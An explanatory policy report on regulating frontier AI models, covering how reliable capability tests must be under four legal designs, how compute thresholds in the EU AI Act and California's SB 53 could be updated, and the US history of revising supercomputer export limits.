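The test needs to be more reliable if the law attaches heavier consequences to its result. Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year, four of which are dangerous, and a test detects 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others. In an average year it would correctly flag 3.2 models, wrongly flag 1.6 and miss 0.8. The table shows what those errors would mean under four kinds of law.

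| Legal design | Result of a false alarm | Result of a missed danger | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to test and publish | The developer has to explain a misleading score | The public is falsely reassured | Low: informative and honestly reported |
| Duty to meet one's own thresholds | Unnecessary safeguards, and a reason to loosen the threshold | The developer keeps its promise but leaves the danger in place | Moderate: repeatable within one company |
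| Thresholds set by a regulator | Unnecessary safeguards by order, and probably an appeal | The developer obeys the law but leaves the danger in place | High: comparable across companies and defensible in court |
| Licensing | A harmless product stays off the market | A dangerous product has official approval | Very high: few errors of either kind |

A law requiring developers to test their models and publish the results could work with today's tests, because readers can allow for a test's weaknesses if developers must also describe their methods. But such a law wouldn't stop a developer from publishing an alarming result and releasing the model anyway.

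A law can add a consequence by requiring companies to keep to the thresholds they set themselves. California's SB 53 and the European code both work this way. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to follow the risk frameworks they publish. Each company knows its own test well, and nobody has to compare its scores with a rival's. But a company with strict thresholds is more likely to break the law than one with lax thresholds. In 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks, but the law would still have to stop them from setting those thresholds too high or raising them as their models improved.

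Thresholds set by a regulator would remove that advantage for lax companies. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable. The test would then have to give consistent results across laboratories and across models that work quite differently, and a company facing expensive safeguards would look for any flaw in it. Current tests could probably support such thresholds for one or two well-studied dangers, such as help with known biological weapons, if the law required the developer to prove that its model was below the threshold. The EU could partly achieve this case by case by using Article 93 to order measures that a provider's own framework did not require.

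Licensing, the system used for cars, requires the most accurate test. In the example, a third of refusals would be mistakes, and that share would rise to about 70% if only one of the 20 models were dangerous. A legislature might still accept this if it considered one missed weapon worse than many delayed products, and it could let the regulator refuse a licence whenever the evidence was inconclusive. The test could then be less accurate, but developers and their customers would bear the consequences of its errors. Official approval would also make a missed danger worse, because users and other governments would have less reason to keep looking for it.

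## How a threshold is kept up to date

A compute threshold goes out of date as models improve, as does a test named in a statute. Lawmakers can lower the threshold to keep it at the same level of capability, or raise it to keep it close to the compute used to train the largest current models. They can use the evidence on efficiency to work out how far to move it for either aim, but they have to choose the aim on other grounds.

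### Two thresholds that move apart

If training methods become g times as efficient each year, a threshold that starts at T₀ and is meant to mark a constant level of capability must fall after t years to

T(t) = T₀ / gᵗ

At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations takes about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. To keep covering the same capability, the threshold has to fall tenfold about every 15 months (ln 10 / ln 6 years). Their estimates for three model families ranged from fourfold to twentyfold a year, which would mean a tenfold cut every 20 months at the low end and every nine months at the high end.

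A threshold that follows the largest training runs has to rise as those runs grow. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), including Lennart Heim, estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. They wrote for the European Commission's research centre, but their advice is not the Commission's position. The table uses the lower rate, fourfold a year.

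| Aim | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the same capability | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| Keep pace with the largest training runs | 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 6.4 × 10²⁷ |

After two years the two thresholds are almost 600 times apart, and one that stayed at 10²⁶ would serve neither aim.

### Reasons to lower it and reasons to raise it

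Regulators may lower a threshold because a dangerous ability is just as dangerous when it takes less compute to produce. But a falling threshold soon reaches small developers. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million and 2.8 × 10²⁴ cost about $2 million. If a dollar also buys twice as much computing after two years, the smaller amount would then cost about $1 million. A law that at first covered only a handful of rich companies would then cover start-ups and perhaps some university groups.

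A falling threshold would also start to cover old models. Suppose a company trained a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations when the threshold was 10²⁶. Two years later the threshold has fallen to 2.8 × 10²⁴, and the model is now above it even though its capabilities haven't changed. Erben and colleagues note that lawmakers might have to add a condition about when a model was developed. The simplest version would hold each model to the threshold in force when its developer trained it.

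Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall, because society may get better at coping with a given capability. For example, if software companies use AI to fix flaws before attackers find them, a model that could once have helped cause a serious breach may become fairly harmless. But this limit holds only if the world does not become more vulnerable. Heim and Koessler also say that malicious users may become more numerous or more willing to use AI. The threshold might then have to fall faster than efficiency improves.

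The best reason to raise a threshold is that regulators have learned more about the risks of the models it covers. They impose duties on large models because such models might be dangerous, so if a whole generation turns out to be harmless, there is little point in evaluating similar models.

Cheaper computing is a weaker reason to raise a threshold. It lets more companies afford to train a model with 10²⁵ operations, but it does not change what such a model can do. Heim and Koessler say that a regulator who raises the threshold for this reason accepts more risk in return for less work and a lighter burden on developers. The AI Act nevertheless lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the developments that could justify changing its thresholds, which Heim and Koessler suspect is a misunderstanding.

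The extra work could be considerable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that the number of models above any fixed threshold will grow at an accelerating rate through 2028. Erben and colleagues predicted how many models would have passed 10²⁵ operations at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with intervals running from 25 to 2,007 models. Such a wide range would do little to help an agency decide how many evaluators to hire.

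They recommended raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ so that the Commission could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They thought this approach would be undermined if developers kept improving the same pretrained models with post-training that used little compute, or if efficiency started to improve faster than compute grows. They saw no sign of the first in 2025 and considered the second more pressing.

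The recommendation looks much worse now that Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If the Commission had followed it, some of the world's best models would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the Commission would have had to establish each model's capabilities in some other way.

### A fixed level of danger or the current frontier

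The AI Act and California's SB 53 both mainly target frontier models. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler reason that legislators would have given a date if they had meant the most advanced models of 2024. The European Commission takes the same view in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, which says updates would ensure that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". In California, a yearly review must cover whether the definition of a frontier model still applies to models at the frontier.

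This aim suits finding new dangers but not controlling known ones, because a model with a dangerous ability doesn't become safe when a more capable model is released. Erben and colleagues would deal with the spread of such abilities mainly through other rules and lower the threshold only as a last resort. The EU has one such rule, which lets the Commission designate smaller models. SB 53 has no equivalent, so California would need new legislation.

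A law could pursue both aims with two thresholds. One that falls over time could trigger a light duty, such as notification or a quick automated test, while one that rises could trigger full evaluations. The Commission has said that it could add thresholds as well as change the existing one.

Capability thresholds need less adjustment, but they also go out of date, both because models outgrow the tests and because better defences can make an ability less dangerous. If every company that sells synthetic DNA screened its orders reliably, a model that could explain how to order a pathogen's genes would pose less risk. The regulator would then have reason to relax the threshold, even though the model had not changed.

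### Who can change the number

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without a new vote on the Act. The European Parliament and the Council (which represents national governments) have three months to object and can extend that by another three. The Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the article sets no timetable. By contrast, the Commission must review its list of high-risk uses of AI every year, according to a copy of its FAQ kept by ITM (2025), a German research institute.

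The California Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update the law's definitions, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The recommendations go to the legislature, which would have to pass a bill to change the threshold. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have allowed faster changes, because a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model every year by regulation.

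Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year, supported by a permanent expert body that could call an extra one after a breakthrough. At fourfold yearly growth, the largest training runs double in size between reviews, so the regulator would have to allow for that when setting the threshold. Training typically takes two to six months, so the rules could change partway through. Erben and colleagues therefore propose publishing a projected range for future thresholds. However, when reviews are predictable, companies can time their training runs, or what they disclose, to influence the outcome.

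A threshold set as a fraction of the compute used to train the largest known model would rise automatically as that model is surpassed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that a threshold of one tenth would cover about 15 models a year, and that this number would stay roughly stable. A threshold of about a third would cover about seven. A regulator could plan its staffing around these estimates, though the paper's uncertainty intervals are wide.

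The main problem is that a single company can move the threshold for everyone. Suppose the largest model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the threshold is a tenth of that, 5 × 10²⁵. If a company then spends 5 × 10²⁷ operations on an inefficient training run, the threshold rises to 5 × 10²⁶, and every new model below that is exempt, however capable it is. Companies also keep their compute figures secret, so the regulator might not know where the threshold should be.

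A percentile threshold is less sensitive to one enormous model, but it depends on how many minor models the regulator counts. The top 5% is 25 models if the regulator counts 500, and 100 if it counts 2,000. Covering a set number of models, such as the top 15, avoids this problem. But a developer could not tell before training whether its model would make the list, and knowing that in advance is one of the main advantages of using compute.

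### The Commission's record on 10²⁵

The Commission has discussed revising its threshold since at least mid-2025 but has not changed it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, July 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

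The Commission preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital rules, and the Digital Omnibus it proposed that November did not change the threshold. Euronews (2025) reported that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the proposal had missed a chance to raise an "outdated" threshold.

In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, citing an internal Commission note seen by the news service MLex. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update in April, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ operations within months.

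The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵, and there has been no public sign of a delegated act since. The scientific panel that advises on the Act met in late November to plan its first work. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists evaluations and several kinds of risk among the subjects, but not the threshold.

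This delay has probably done less harm than a quick decision would have. Most of the pressure was to raise the threshold, which would have left the Act covering fewer of 2026's leading models. Keeping 10²⁵ burdens providers of ordinary models, who have to notify the Commission and argue for an exemption. The Commission could reduce that burden by deciding such cases quickly, without moving the threshold.

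### How the United States revised its supercomputer limits

The United States had to revise its compute threshold for computer exports repeatedly in the 1990s and early 2000s. It required a licence to export machines above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to keep powerful computers away from foreign weapons programmes. In 1994 the government raised the speed that defined a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 1,500. It then set separate limits for different groups of countries. The table shows the limits for a group that included China, India and Russia.

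| Announced | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The military limit stayed at 2,000 MTOPS for almost four years, then rose 95-fold over the next two and a half years. By 1999 the old limit was so low that Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a supercomputer under the export rules. A 1997 law had also slowed revisions by requiring the president to report to Congress 180 days before a higher limit could take effect. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

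Officials justified the increases largely by how easily foreign buyers could get these computers. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, criticised this reasoning in 2002. It found that the case for raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS focused on availability and did not properly assess how a foreign military could use the computers. Officials had originally based the limit on the danger the computers posed, but had come to base it on what the government could still control.

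That change made some sense for exports, since refusing to sell a computer achieves little if the buyer can easily get one elsewhere. The argument is weaker for AI safety duties. Testing a model for dangerous abilities can still prevent harm when many companies can train a similar one, so wide availability mainly increases the cost of supervision.

Raising the limit also could not fix a flaw in the measure it used. In December 2000 the GAO reported that controls on individual machines were ineffective because a buyer could link many slower computers together, and that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure. The government replaced MTOPS in 2006 with "adjusted peak performance", which counts high-precision calculations and gives different weights to different kinds of processor. The new limit for the same group of countries began at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, and by 2014 the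 government had raised it to 8 trillion.
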